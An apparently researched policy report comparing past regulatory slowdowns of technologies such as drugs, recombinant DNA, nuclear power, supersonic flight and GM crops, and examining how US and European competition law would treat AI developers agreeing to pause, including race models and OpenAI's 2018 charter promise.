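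Nuclear plant costs were rising, and plants were being cancelled, before the accident at Three Mile Island. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government report that found cost increases of 15 to 20 percent from March 1967 to March 1968. Changing interpretations of the safety requirements were one cause, but wages, material prices and interest rates were also rising. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, point out that 40 percent of American cancellations came before the accident, and that the industry already faced uncertain demand and strong competition.

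Two groups have tried to measure how much regulators contributed to the rise in nuclear plant costs. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Extra reviews and redesigns due to regulation could have caused much of this, but so could bad management. According to one set of interviews, skilled workers were idle or unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because of missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and clashing schedules. The researchers also studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor, and attributed about 30 percent of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to direct interference by safety staff. That building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant, so the 30 percent figure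 may not hold for the rest of the plant.

Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, modelled the cost gap between a well-run American plant and a typical one, both entering service in 1987. The typical plant cost $1.31 billion more. In the model, the regulator accounts for 22 percent of the difference, and designers and managers account for 41 percent. Both plants had to satisfy the regulator, so the 22 percent excludes any cost that regulation added to both.

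Construction costs abroad offer another test of the explanations. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* covers 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much faster in the United States than elsewhere and fell in South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and runs all the plants. Koomey and colleagues reply that the South Korean figures came from the utility without an independent audit, and that costs rose in almost every other country from the 1970s.

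Even people who accept the South Korean figures draw different lessons from them. Pielke gives much of the credit to South Korea's practice of building the same design repeatedly. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* counters that standard designs have come from state ownership and planning, and that regulation better explains the American problem.

Rules that changed during construction probably made American nuclear plants much more expensive, but nobody has convincingly separated their effect from the effects of poor management and weak demand. The Cato Institute notes that some of the rules followed real accidents, such as the 1975 fire that burned safety cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

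The United States still has the world's largest fleet of reactors, according to the MIT Climate Portal (2026), but since 2000 its utilities have cancelled plans for more than 30 reactors and completed three. China's nuclear output has grown almost ninefold in two decades, and Pielke expects its capacity may pass America's within ten years.

### Supersonic flight over land

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special authorisation. Aircraft flying that fast make shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency wanted to prevent booms, but it banned the speed itself because researchers could not say how loud a boom people would tolerate.

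Even a supersonic airliner with no audible boom therefore could not have flown commercially over the United States. The FAA foresaw such aircraft in 1973 and offered authorisations partly so that their makers could prove the designs worked, but the authorisations cover research and testing, not passenger services.

The FAA later tried several times to write rules for new supersonic aircraft. In 1990 it proposed noise limits for take-off and landing, then withdrew them in 1994 because it wanted more research. In 2018 Congress told it to take the lead on supersonic rules, and in June 2025 the president ordered it to repeal the ban. In June 2026 it proposed limiting the sonic boom to 0.11 pounds per square foot of extra air pressure at the ground. It took comments until 17 August, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). DLA Piper (2026)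 described the ban as still in force later that month, 53 years after it began.

Nobody appears to have measured how much the ban slowed the technology. Congress had already stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, so the ban can't explain that cancellation. The British and French airliner Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic from 1976 to 2003, but it burned a lot of fuel and only two airlines kept it in regular service. No supersonic airliner is in service today. The ban did close the routes between New York and California to any successor to Concorde, and it removed most of the reward for making a quieter one.

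### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Companies need approval from the European Union (EU) before they can sell or plant a new genetically modified (GM) crop there. In late 1998 the approvals stopped, though no law required this. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM food and tracing its origin.

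The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. They argued that Europe was protecting its own businesses, according to GMWatch's *WTO's decision on GM foods in Europe did not cover safety issues*. European officials denied that a moratorium existed, but the WTO panel found that one had been in effect between June 1999 and August 2003, when the panel was set up (WTO, 2006). The panel called it "de facto" because nobody had formally adopted it, and "general" because it held up every pending application, according to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law.

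The panel objected to undue delay and did not decide whether GM crops are safe. A government that had assessed a crop on time and then rejected it on scientific evidence would therefore have been in a stronger position. The moratorium was over by the time of the ruling in September 2006. The labelling and tracing rules had taken effect in April 2004, and the EU had approved a type of sweetcorn the following month.

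Research fell along with approvals. Field trials dropped by about 80 percent between 1998 and 2003, according to Times Higher Education's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* (2003), which reported a survey for the European Commission. The survey attributed the drop mainly to the unclear legal situation, yet only about 22 percent of respondents gave that as their main reason for cancelling projects. European shoppers distrusted GM food, and supermarkets were removing it from their shelves. Public hostility probably hurt research directly, as well as by leading politicians to block approvals.

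Farmers outside Europe kept planting GM crops. *The regulatory regime and its impact on innovation activities in agro-food biotechnology* (Menrad, 2004) contrasts Europe's halt with the millions of hectares planted in the United States. Menrad warned in Times Higher Education's *Putting GM trials back on the table* that companies would move their research out of Europe if the moratorium continued. The Earlham Institute, a British research centre that favours gene editing, says global seed companies did withdraw their operations.

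Trials of GM crops did not recover after 2004. Testbiotech (2026), a German group critical of genetic engineering, reports that researchers and companies used to submit more than 250 applications in some years but now submit very few. Several governments kept national bans on planting, and European livestock farmers continued to import GM feed.

### The five cases compared

| Target | Legal form | Duration | Effect on the technology | Who led afterwards |
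|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs without proof that they work (US) | Statute requiring FDA approval before sale | Since 1962 | New chemical entities fell from 41.5 to 16.1 a year; the law's share is disputed | Britain gained on the US in new drugs, but largely from companies that sold in both countries |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | Voluntary halt, then conditions on federal grants | Halt of seven months; strict rules until about 1982 | Delay of two or three years at most | US laboratories and companies |
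| Unsafe nuclear plants (US) | Federal licence for each plant, with changes during construction | Continuing | Much higher costs and few new plants since the 1980s; cause disputed | The US still has the largest fleet, but China is catching up |
| Sonic booms over land (US) | Regulation banning the speed | Since 1973; repeal proposed in 2026 | Not measured | Britain and France until 2003, then nobody |
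| New GM crops (EU) | Unofficial blocking of approvals | About 1998 to 2004 | Field trials fell by about 80 percent and stayed low | The US and other growers outside Europe |

Countries that slowed a technology fell behind when companies could do the same work elsewhere and still find customers. Seed companies could sell to American farmers, and China could build reactors whatever American regulators demanded. Drug companies could not escape the FDA so easily, because they wanted to sell to American patients.

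### What the cases suggest about AI

In a 2022 essay on slowing AI, Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued that societies often leave valuable technologies undeveloped or develop them slowly, and that they can do so without a worldwide ban. Her examples included nuclear power, GM food and recombinant DNA. The essay challenged an argument often made by people who think AI can't be slowed, that someone will always build a technology that is valuable enough.

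AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases more systematically. A case qualifies if someone passed up a technology that could have brought them substantial value, because of harms that would not have fallen directly on them. Possible examples are human genetic engineering and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). This definition usefully excludes companies that drop a product because it would lose money. It also excludes failed attempts at restraint, such as the 1949 recommendation by scientists advising the US government against developing the hydrogen bomb, which President Truman overrode a few months later. The collection can therefore show that restraint is possible, but estimating how often it works would also require a list of failures.

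Another objection is that little money was at stake in some of the cases. Concorde had few buyers, and in 1974 nobody was selling anything made with recombinant DNA. The drug law is a better test, because new drugs were very profitable and their number still fell by more than half. But a company earns almost nothing from a drug it can't sell, whereas an AI developer can use an unreleased model for its own research. So a rule that controlled only sales would slow AI less than the drug law slowed new drugs.

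Compliance was also easier to check. Inspectors can visit a reactor, people under a flight path hear a sonic boom, and a field trial takes place outdoors. Recombinant DNA work was harder to check because a biologist could have done a forbidden experiment in secret. Scientists complied anyway, partly because an unpublished experiment did little for a career, and the NIH could later cut off a grant. Frontier AI developers pay for their own research and can profit from results they keep secret, so neither pressure would work on them.

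### Why some halts ended

Berg's group tied its halt to a meeting to assess the hazards, and the meeting took place within a year. The guidelines that followed had no expiry date, but they rested on a factual question that experiments could answer. A standing committee met regularly to consider the results, and the NIH could then relax the guidelines without a new law. Many of the scientists who had asked for caution also wanted to get on with the research, so the committee heard from them whenever it moved slowly.

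The supersonic ban had an equally factual basis, but the FAA never specified an acceptable level of sonic boom. Manufacturers could not design an aircraft to meet a nonexistent standard, and the agency had little reason to write one when no manufacturer was ready to build. The deadlock ended only with an order from the president.

Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops shows that meeting the conditions for ending a pause may not be enough to restart a technology. The five governments got the labelling and tracing rules they had asked for, and approvals resumed. But most of the planting and research did not, because many voters objected to the crops themselves and labels did not change their minds.

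The requirement to get drugs approved is permanent, but it has slowed drug development without stopping it, because each company knows what it must prove and can start selling once it has proved it. American reactor builders also had to get each plant approved, but the requirements could change after they had poured the concrete. A utility that can't predict which requirements its finished plant will have to meet may decide not to order one, even if no regulator has refused it a licence.

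A pause on AI training could end as the recombinant DNA halt did if it specified the evidence needed to lift it and gave someone the authority to act on that evidence. It would also have to let researchers collect the evidence. If the only way to learn whether a more capable model is controllable were to train one, a complete ban on training would make that condition impossible to meet, much as the early NIH rules made it harder to measure the risks they were meant to contain.

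## Safety as a defence in competition law, 1978 to 2023

If AI developers agreed to pause without a law authorising it and a customer sued, they would presumably argue that they had restricted competition to protect the public. Since the 1970s, engineers, dentists, defence lawyers and colleges have all made some version of this argument to the US Supreme Court, and all have lost. The argument has more scope under European law, mainly for environmental aims.

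### The engineers who would not bid

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers who designed bridges, offices and factories for clients. Its code of ethics forbade members to quote prices that a client could compare with other engineers' prices. The client had to choose an engineer by reputation before discussing the fee. If they could not agree on one, the client could start again with another engineer. The Justice Department sued the society in 1972.

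The society had a serious argument against giving work to the lowest bidder. Engineers' fees came to about 5 percent of the cost of construction, but their decisions determined 50 to 80 percent of that cost. Suppose a building costs $10 million and the engineer charges $500,000. A client who gets the fee down to $400,000 saves $100,000, but loses $200,000 if a hasty design adds 2 percent to the cost of the building. The society added that a hasty design could be unsafe, so choosing the lowest bidder endangered the public.

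The trial judge ruled the ban illegal without deciding whether any of this was true. The society wanted the courts to weigh its evidence, but in 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court held that they did not need to. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, accepted that price competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective work. But he explained that under the rule of reason, despite its name, courts consider only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not every reasonable argument for it. The ban could protect the public only by keeping fees up, so the society's defence confirmed that the ban harmed competition. Stevens called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

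He also refused to make an exception for dangerous products. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all hurt people if they are badly made, and an exception for all such products would have left little of the act. Anyone who thought competition was wrong for a particular industry could ask Congress for an exemption, as Congress had already granted to farm cooperatives and insurers.

The ruling applied only to engineers acting together. A client could still choose an engineer without asking about price, and an engineer could refuse to quote until he understood the job. The society relied heavily on a law in which Congress had told federal agencies to hire engineers in roughly the way the society favoured. Stevens replied that one buyer's decision not to seek bids does not entitle the sellers to impose that decision on every other buyer. By the same logic, a government department could refuse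 to buy untested AI models, but developers could not agree to withhold them from everyone else.

In a footnote, Stevens accepted some restrictions on how a company sells a hazardous product, as long as they do not harm competition and mainly serve to protect the public or shield the company from liability. He cited a 1970 appeals court ruling for Wella, which had stopped a dealer from selling its professional hair products to the general public. An AI developer could probably offer a model with dangerous biological knowledge only to vetted laboratories and hold its resellers to the same terms. However, that would be one company's policy for its own product, not an agreement among rivals.

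Five of the eight justices who took part joined the whole opinion. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, thought the court did not need to decide whether benefits other than competition could ever justify a profession's rule. Blackmun still voted against the engineers because their ban was far too broad. It stopped engineers from bidding against each other even when the client had given them all full details of the job.

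### Dentists, defence lawyers and colleges

In the 1970s dental insurers tried to hold down costs by paying only for the cheapest adequate treatment. To judge what was adequate, they asked dentists to send X-rays with their claims. Some dentists in Indiana agreed among themselves to refuse. Their federation had fewer than 100 members, but it included nearly all the dental specialists around Anderson and about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette, and insurers there could not get the X-rays.

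The dentists said they were protecting patients. They argued that an X-ray alone is a poor basis for a diagnosis, so an insurer that relied on one might refuse to pay for treatment that a patient needed. One of the federation's founders had said more frankly in a 1974 speech that "the name of the game is money", a remark the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986).

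The justices ruled unanimously against the dentists, without using the per se rule. They treated the dentists' argument as the same one the engineers had made, that customers who get the information they want will make dangerous choices with it. They also doubted the dentists' factual claims, because insurers compete for customers and so have some reason to pay for adequate care, and the dentists had not shown that any patient had come to harm. The justices wrote that the evidence would have been too weak "even if" concern for patients could sometimes justify such an agreement. That wording gives a defendant with better evidence a slight basis for raising the same defence, although the main reasoning in the opinion counts against it.

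The federation also claimed that Indiana law barred insurers' clerks from evaluating X-rays. The Department of Justice answered in its brief that enforcing such a policy would be a job for state officials. The justices agreed that competitors may not collude to stop something merely because it is illegal. Private collusion that fits a state's policy escapes federal antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. A state law that endorsed joint pauses would therefore not protect AI developers unless state officials also supervised the pauses.

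In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their hourly pay. The city soon gave in. When the case reached the Supreme Court in 1990, the justices were willing to assume that the old rates had been too low and that higher pay had improved their clients' defence. They still condemned the boycott under the per se rule, without applying the rule of reason. This is probably the worst precedent for a pause among these cases, because the court ruled against the lawyers even though it accepted that their cause was good.

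In the college football case of 1984, the NCAA lost its limits on televised games, which had also begun with a claim about the public good. In 1951 a committee warned that television could damage the nation's "overall athletic and physical system". The association declared a moratorium on televised games and commissioned research into their effect on attendance. The research continued for several years, but limits on television lasted for more than three decades. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged the association's good motives and its role in college sport, but said that good motives do not justify an agreement that harms competition. The association's non-profit status did not protect it either, and an AI developer organised as a charity or a public benefit corporation should expect the same treatment.

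The NCAA was back before the U.S. Supreme Court in 2021 in *Alston*, a case about what colleges may give their athletes. The court applied the rule of reason to limits on education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships and paid internships, and upheld an order against them. The NCAA had argued for more lenient treatment because it pursued social aims beyond commerce. In an opinion that left the 1978 ruling largely intact, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for a unanimous court that it had regularly refused such requests and that the NCAA, too, should take its request to Congress.

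### Benefits that count

In the dentists' case, the justices said that an agreement could survive the rule of reason if it had a benefit such as greater efficiency in running a market or providing goods and services. Two developers that share a method for testing models, for instance, might each spend less on testing and release better products. This gain counts because it reaches customers through the market. A bystander's safety does not count by itself, nor does a gain in safety or ethics that comes from weakening competition. Hovenkamp (2023) writes that case law has been explicit from the start that antitrust protects against lower output, and lowering output is the purpose of a pause.

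In the football case, the justices accepted that colleges could require players to be unpaid and attend classes, because fans valued college football as something different from the professional game. The one idea useful to AI developers is that no college could keep up those standards alone, since its team would lose to colleges that dropped them. Developers make a similar complaint about safety. A company that spends an extra six months on testing loses customers to one that does not, so careful development may survive only if companies agree to it.

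But the colleges' standards widened the choice of sport. To use the precedent, developers would have to show that customers want a thoroughly tested model as a distinct product and that nobody would offer one without the agreement. A pause that only keeps the next model off the market does not widen choice. If customers wanted slower, safer models, a developer could sell one without an agreement with its rivals.

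Meese (2021) argues that the football ruling was already too generous. In his view, the court should have required a possible redeeming virtue in the television limits themselves. Instead, it applied the rule of reason to all of the sports leagues' restrictions because some other restrictions are necessary for sport. He returned to the criticism in *Requiem for a Lightweight* (2022). A judge who followed Meese would require AI developers to name a benefit to competition from the pause itself, and useful cooperation on testing or security would not be enough.

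### Steel pipes and the electrical code

Many safety standards come from private associations in which the affected companies can vote. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that most American states and cities adopt. In 1980 its members were due to vote on whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through a building. Plastic was cheaper and easier to install than steel. The steel makers, who stood to lose a great deal of business, said plastic could give off toxic fumes in a fire, which was a reasonable concern.

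They recruited 230 people to join the association, paid their expenses and told them how to vote. The meeting rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 391. A plastics manufacturer sued the largest steel conduit maker, and the jury awarded it $3.8 million before trebling, according to Judge Lumbard, who wrote the appeals court's opinion.

Companies that lobby a government are immune from antitrust liability for what the government then does, and the steel makers claimed the same immunity. The U.S. Supreme Court refused it in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) because the fire association had no official authority and its members included companies that competed with one another. The Court said the value of private standards depends on safeguards that stop members with a financial interest from biasing them. The steel makers had broken none of the association's rules,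 but that did not excuse them. The Department of Justice has since quoted the ruling in a court filing to explain why trade associations deserve scrutiny.

The ruling matters for a pause because somebody has to decide when a model is too dangerous. If developers write the test for this, those in the lead could set it so that their own models pass and a newcomer's fails, perhaps while sincerely believing in it. A private safety body would need voting rules that keep any group of companies from controlling the result. Asking the government for a pause is much safer legally. Developers may lobby Congress together for a compulsory halt, even one that suits them commercially, because Congress, not the developers, would be restricting competition.

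### Whether extreme risk changes the analysis

Stevens based the 1978 ruling on the assumption that every part of a bargain, including safety, tends to improve when buyers can choose among competing offers. A driver who fears for his life will pay for better brakes, so the assumption is plausible when the buyer bears the danger, but it is much less plausible when most of the danger falls on other people.

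Suppose a new AI model would be worth $200 million to its customers but has a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage to everyone else. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the world would be $800 million better off without the model. Yet customers will buy it, and a developer that holds back alone loses the sale to a rival. Competition therefore makes the outcome worse, and developers could improve it by agreeing not to release the model.

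But third parties were at risk in the engineers' case too. People who drive across a bridge did not hire its designer, and Stevens explicitly mentioned harm to the public. Advocates of a pause therefore need another distinction, and the best one is that a catastrophe cannot be corrected. If a bridge falls, the victims' families can sue, engineers can learn from the failure, and the legislature can change the building code, but none of this is possible after human extinction. Stevens could tolerate "occasional exceptions" to the benefits of competition because the country would survive them. On this view, a rule that made sense for ordinary hazards does not settle a case that the judges who made it never considered. Judges wrote the present test because the Sherman Act doesn't define an unreasonable restraint, and they could in principle revise it.

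The reply is that courts are poorly placed to judge how likely a catastrophe is. The judge in a customers' lawsuit would hear experts chosen and paid by the two sides, and the developers would know far more about their models than anyone else in court. Another judge might reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. The exception would also be hard to confine to AI, because chemical makers or DNA synthesis companies could cite possible disasters of their own to justify agreeing to produce less. A legislature can call witnesses from every side, decide who bears the cost, appoint an official to check compliance and set a date for the law to expire, and voters can remove its members if they get it wrong.

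The weakness of this answer is that Congress may not act in time. Courts that send every plea to the legislature assume it can respond, and judges ruling on engineering fees did not have to consider what happens if it can't. Still, a pause could happen without a court approving it first. Antitrust cases usually take years, and executives who believed a disaster was weeks away could stop together and defend themselves later. The law is a bigger obstacle to a long pause over a risk that informed people dispute, which is also when an outside decision-maker is most useful.

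The argument from catastrophe is a strong criticism of the law but a poor guide to what American judges will do. Felstead sees some merit in it, but thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry. He favours a narrow mechanism for coordinating on safety rather than a general exemption for AI developers, with conditions that stop companies from using it to cover ordinary collusion.

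### Public aims in European law

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has allowed some restrictions for reasons unrelated to competition. Its leading case, *Wouters* (2002), concerned Dutch lawyers who wanted to form partnerships with accountants at Arthur Andersen and Price Waterhouse, which the Dutch bar prohibited. The court agreed that the rule restricted competition, since clients might have wanted legal and accounting advice from one firm. But a lawyer must be independent and keep clients' secrets, while an accountant may have to certify the same clients' accounts to outsiders. The court held that the rule did not breach the treaty, because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law.

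In *Meca-Medina* (2006) the court applied this reasoning to sport. Two long-distance swimmers, suspended after testing positive for the steroid nandrolone, argued that the anti-doping rules were an unlawful agreement. The court held that fair sport requires such rules and penalties to enforce them, and that they are lawful if they go no further than necessary. It found that the swimmers had not shown that the rules or penalties were excessive.

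In December 2023 the court made it much harder for an association of AI developers to present a pause as another professional rule with a public purpose. The case concerned the European Super League, a football competition that twelve leading clubs had announced in 2021. FIFA and UEFA, the governing bodies of world and European football, required anyone starting a new competition to get their permission, and threatened clubs and players who took part without it. They had no clear and objective criteria for granting permission, and they ran competitions that a new one would compete with.

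The court narrowed the *Wouters* exception. It applies only if the companies or associations have a legitimate aim in the public interest, their method is genuinely necessary, and the harm to competition does not go beyond what the aim requires. It does not cover agreements whose object is to restrict competition, which are lawful only if they meet the four conditions of Article 101(3). The German carmakers' agreement on exhaust cleaning fell into this category, and a pause would limit technical development much more directly, so AI developers would probably have to rely on those conditions.

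That exception is demanding, but companies have used it to justify agreeing to stop making a product. In a decision published in 2000, the Commission approved an agreement by nearly all of Europe's washing-machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. The manufacturers would still compete on price, design and performance, but prices would rise because the dropped models were among the cheapest. A typical buyer would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills within a few years. The Commission also put the environmental benefit to society at more than seven times the extra cost of the machines, though an American court would have had trouble counting cleaner air as a benefit.

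### The Dutch coal plants

A plan to close Dutch coal plants tested the limits of this reasoning. In September 2013 more than forty organisations, including energy companies, trade unions and environmental groups, signed a national energy agreement. Under it, electricity producers were to close five coal-fired power plants built in the 1980s, which had about a tenth of the country's generating capacity. Three would close by the start of 2016 and the other two by the middle of 2017. A producer that closed a plant alone would have lost sales to the others, so the producers had reason to act together.

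The Dutch competition authority, the ACM, assessed the plan that same month. It treated the closures as an agreement among competitors to reduce capacity and then asked whether the benefits could justify it. Its calculation was fairly simple:

1. Less capacity would raise the wholesale price of electricity by about 0.9 percent, costing users about €75 million a year.
2. The closures would reduce emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and soot. The authority valued this at about €30 million a year, based on what the country would otherwise have to spend on achieving the same reduction.
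3. Carbon dioxide added nothing. Power plants in the EU need a permit for every tonne they emit, and the total number of permits is fixed. If the Dutch plants closed, other companies could buy their permits and emit the gas elsewhere.

Electricity users would therefore have lost about €45 million a year overall, and the ACM concluded that the agreement was unlikely to qualify for the exception.

The authority accepted that environmental benefits could count, but found them too small. The result depended heavily on the third step, because a generous value for carbon dioxide could have reversed it. The authority also took the permit system as given, which critics could fairly question because governments can cancel permits. But the companies' agreement did not include cancelling any, so the authority had good reason not to credit it with a reduction in carbon. An AI pause could have the same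 defect. If customers and investors moved to a developer outside the agreement, the risk would move too, and the participants could not claim to have removed it.

The government then closed the plants by law. It set a minimum efficiency for coal-fired power stations, 38 percent from January 2016 and 40 percent from July 2017, which the five old plants could not meet. They shut roughly when the companies had planned. Electricity users presumably paid much the same as they would have under the private agreement, but a public authority answerable to parliament had now made the decision. The rule also applied to coal plants whose owners had never joined the energy agreement. In 2019 parliament banned coal from electricity generation altogether, giving the newest plants until 2030.

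### The European and British guidance of 2023

The Dutch case and others like it left companies unsure which environmental agreements they could make. In June 2023 the European Commission adopted new guidelines on cooperation between competitors, with a chapter on sustainability. The chapter defines sustainability to include human rights and animal welfare as well as pollution, but it still requires companies to compensate the consumers whom a restriction harms.

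Benefits to society can count towards that compensation if the people who benefit substantially overlap with the people who buy the product. Drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the air, so cleaner air can count. Shoppers in Europe who pay more for sustainably grown cotton mostly do not live near the cotton fields, so cleaner water there is unlikely to count. AI developers would do well on this test, because a global catastrophe would also harm people who pay for chatbots. The guidelines also say that eliminating competition for a short time need not break the fourth condition of Article 101(3) if it does not affect competition afterwards. A brief pause with a fixed end would therefore be easier to defend than an open-ended one.

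Developers would find it harder to prove the benefits of a pause. The Commission wants benefits to be concrete and verifiable. The ACM could look up the cost of removing a tonne of sulphur dioxide, but estimates of the chance that an AI model causes a catastrophe differ enormously, and there are no past cases to check them against. Developers would also have to show that the pause was indispensable, which would be difficult if a public rule could achieve the same thing.

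Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its Green Agreements Guidance in October 2023. For most environmental agreements, the CMA similarly looks for benefits to the consumers who buy the products concerned. For agreements that fight climate change, however, companies may count the benefits to everyone in the United Kingdom. Suppose an agreement costs a million customers £10 each and brings climate benefits worth £1 to each of 60 million people, including those customers. The ordinary approach would count only the customers' £1 million of benefits, too little to cover their £10 million of costs, while the climate exception would count the full £60 million.

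The CMA said that climate change is a special kind of threat because of its scale, the public's concern about it, and British governments' binding commitments to tackle it. This is about as close as a competition authority has come to accepting that an extreme risk changes the analysis. Advocates of an AI pause could make the first two points about AI, but the third would be harder, because Britain has no legally binding target for limiting AI capabilities. In climate policy, Parliament had already decided that emissions must fall, and the CMA was helping companies contribute to that goal.

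The guidance covers only environmental agreements. Companies planning one can ask the CMA for informal advice, and the CMA does not expect to fine companies that consulted it openly and dealt with its concerns. But the guidance does not bind the courts, so a customer who pays more because of an approved agreement can still sue.

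## Proposals for AI developers to pause together, 2018 to 2025

The European and British guidance lets companies restrict competition when they can demonstrate the benefits. Advocates of an AI pause make the broader claim that competition itself makes AI more dangerous, because a developer that takes time to be careful may lose to one that doesn't. Researchers modeled this argument mathematically five years before any developer promised to act on it.

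### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

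A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. By cutting its precautions slightly, a team improves its chance of winning, but makes a disaster more likely if it does win. With n teams, these two effects balance when

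s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of a disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and five teams run a 60 percent risk.

In the first of these examples, each team wins half the time and succeeds in half of its wins, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would expect 0.5. Both teams would therefore gain from a binding promise to be safe, but without one, each would do better by cutting its own precautions a little. To solve this problem, Armstrong and his co-authors suggested making agreements and encouraging teams to merge, though competition authorities are suspicious of both.

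The model also implies that the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's. A leader that can see a rival close behind has more reason to take chances. Inspectors who verify a pause may also reveal how close the race is, which would make the race more dangerous if the pause broke down.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates of real risk. In the model, the race has a single finish line, and skipping precautions always saves time. Real developers release one AI system after another and can lose customers over a careless release, so they may feel less pressure to skip precautions.

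### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The charter warned of a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

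Felstead points out that the charter never said which projects would qualify or how to measure their chances, so OpenAI could always have decided that its conditions had not been met. The promise to help also creates a legal problem. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and the two companies would then have an agreement under which one left the market.

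OpenAI never had to carry out the promise. Its 2026 principles omit it, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

### When it pays to cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, worked out when a company would choose to be careful. They described safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by rushing.

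Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion if both are careful and $4 billion if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns $12 billion and the careful one earns nothing. Let p be the probability that the other company will be careful. A careful company then earns an average of 10p billion dollars, and a company that rushes earns 12p + 4(1 − p) billion. Rushing earns more for any p, so trusting the other company to be careful is not enough to give a company a financial reason to be careful itself.

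If a company that rushes while the other is careful must pay a $4 billion penalty, its earnings fall to $8 billion, and being careful becomes the better choice when p is more than two-thirds. A company that is 80 percent sure its rival will be careful should then be careful too, while one that is only 50 percent sure should rush. A pact therefore needs penalties to make cheating less profitable and inspections to give each company confidence that the other is being careful.

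Askell and colleagues wrote that companies could agree to keep investing an acceptable amount in safety while still competing on research. They did not propose a halt. They recommended more outside oversight and joint projects that complied with antitrust law. One of their models was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the American nuclear industry inspects its own plants. Observers generally rate it above a similar scheme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a federal regulator can back it with sanctions.

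They also admitted that their argument depends on an advantage to being first. In many markets latecomers do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. In those markets, a company loses less by waiting and may not need a pact.

The following year, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked how a developer could verify that its competitors were following best practice instead of cutting corners. Their suggestions included outside auditors and precise measurement of a project's computing power use. Such measurement would be especially useful for a pause, since a company that has stopped training large models should be using much less computing power for training. But they warned that not every important claim can be verified.

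### How European law would treat the promise

In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua, a competition lawyer, and Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, examined fourteen kinds of cooperation under EU law. They concluded that most could be lawful if companies designed them carefully, though OpenAI's promise was one of the harder cases.

A company that makes such a promise on its own does not breach Article 101, because there is no agreement. But if several companies reach an understanding that each will adopt it, they may breach the article at once, even if none ever has to stop work. Public statements can also be risky. In an investigation of container shipping that ended in 2016, the European Commission took the preliminary view that shipping lines had broken the rules by announcing future price increases, although they had made no direct agreement. If OpenAI's rivals had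 answered its charter with matching promises, the Commission might have viewed the exchange the same way.

Hua and Belfield therefore advised OpenAI not to contact competitors to persuade them to follow its example. The advice may be legally sound, but it makes the promise much less useful, because one company's promise does little to slow a race among several.

Their advice on timing had a similar drawback. Cooperation is easier to defend early, when no company is close to having a product, because less competition is lost. But OpenAI's promise was meant to take effect late, when a rival might be within two years of success.

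Companies could try to rely on the exception in Article 101(3), but they would have to prove that less racing leads to safer AI. Hua and Belfield call the harm from racing a conjecture, while competition law is based on the view that rivalry usually produces better products. They suggest that companies might find it easier to defend a safety agreement by pointing to cost savings from joint research.

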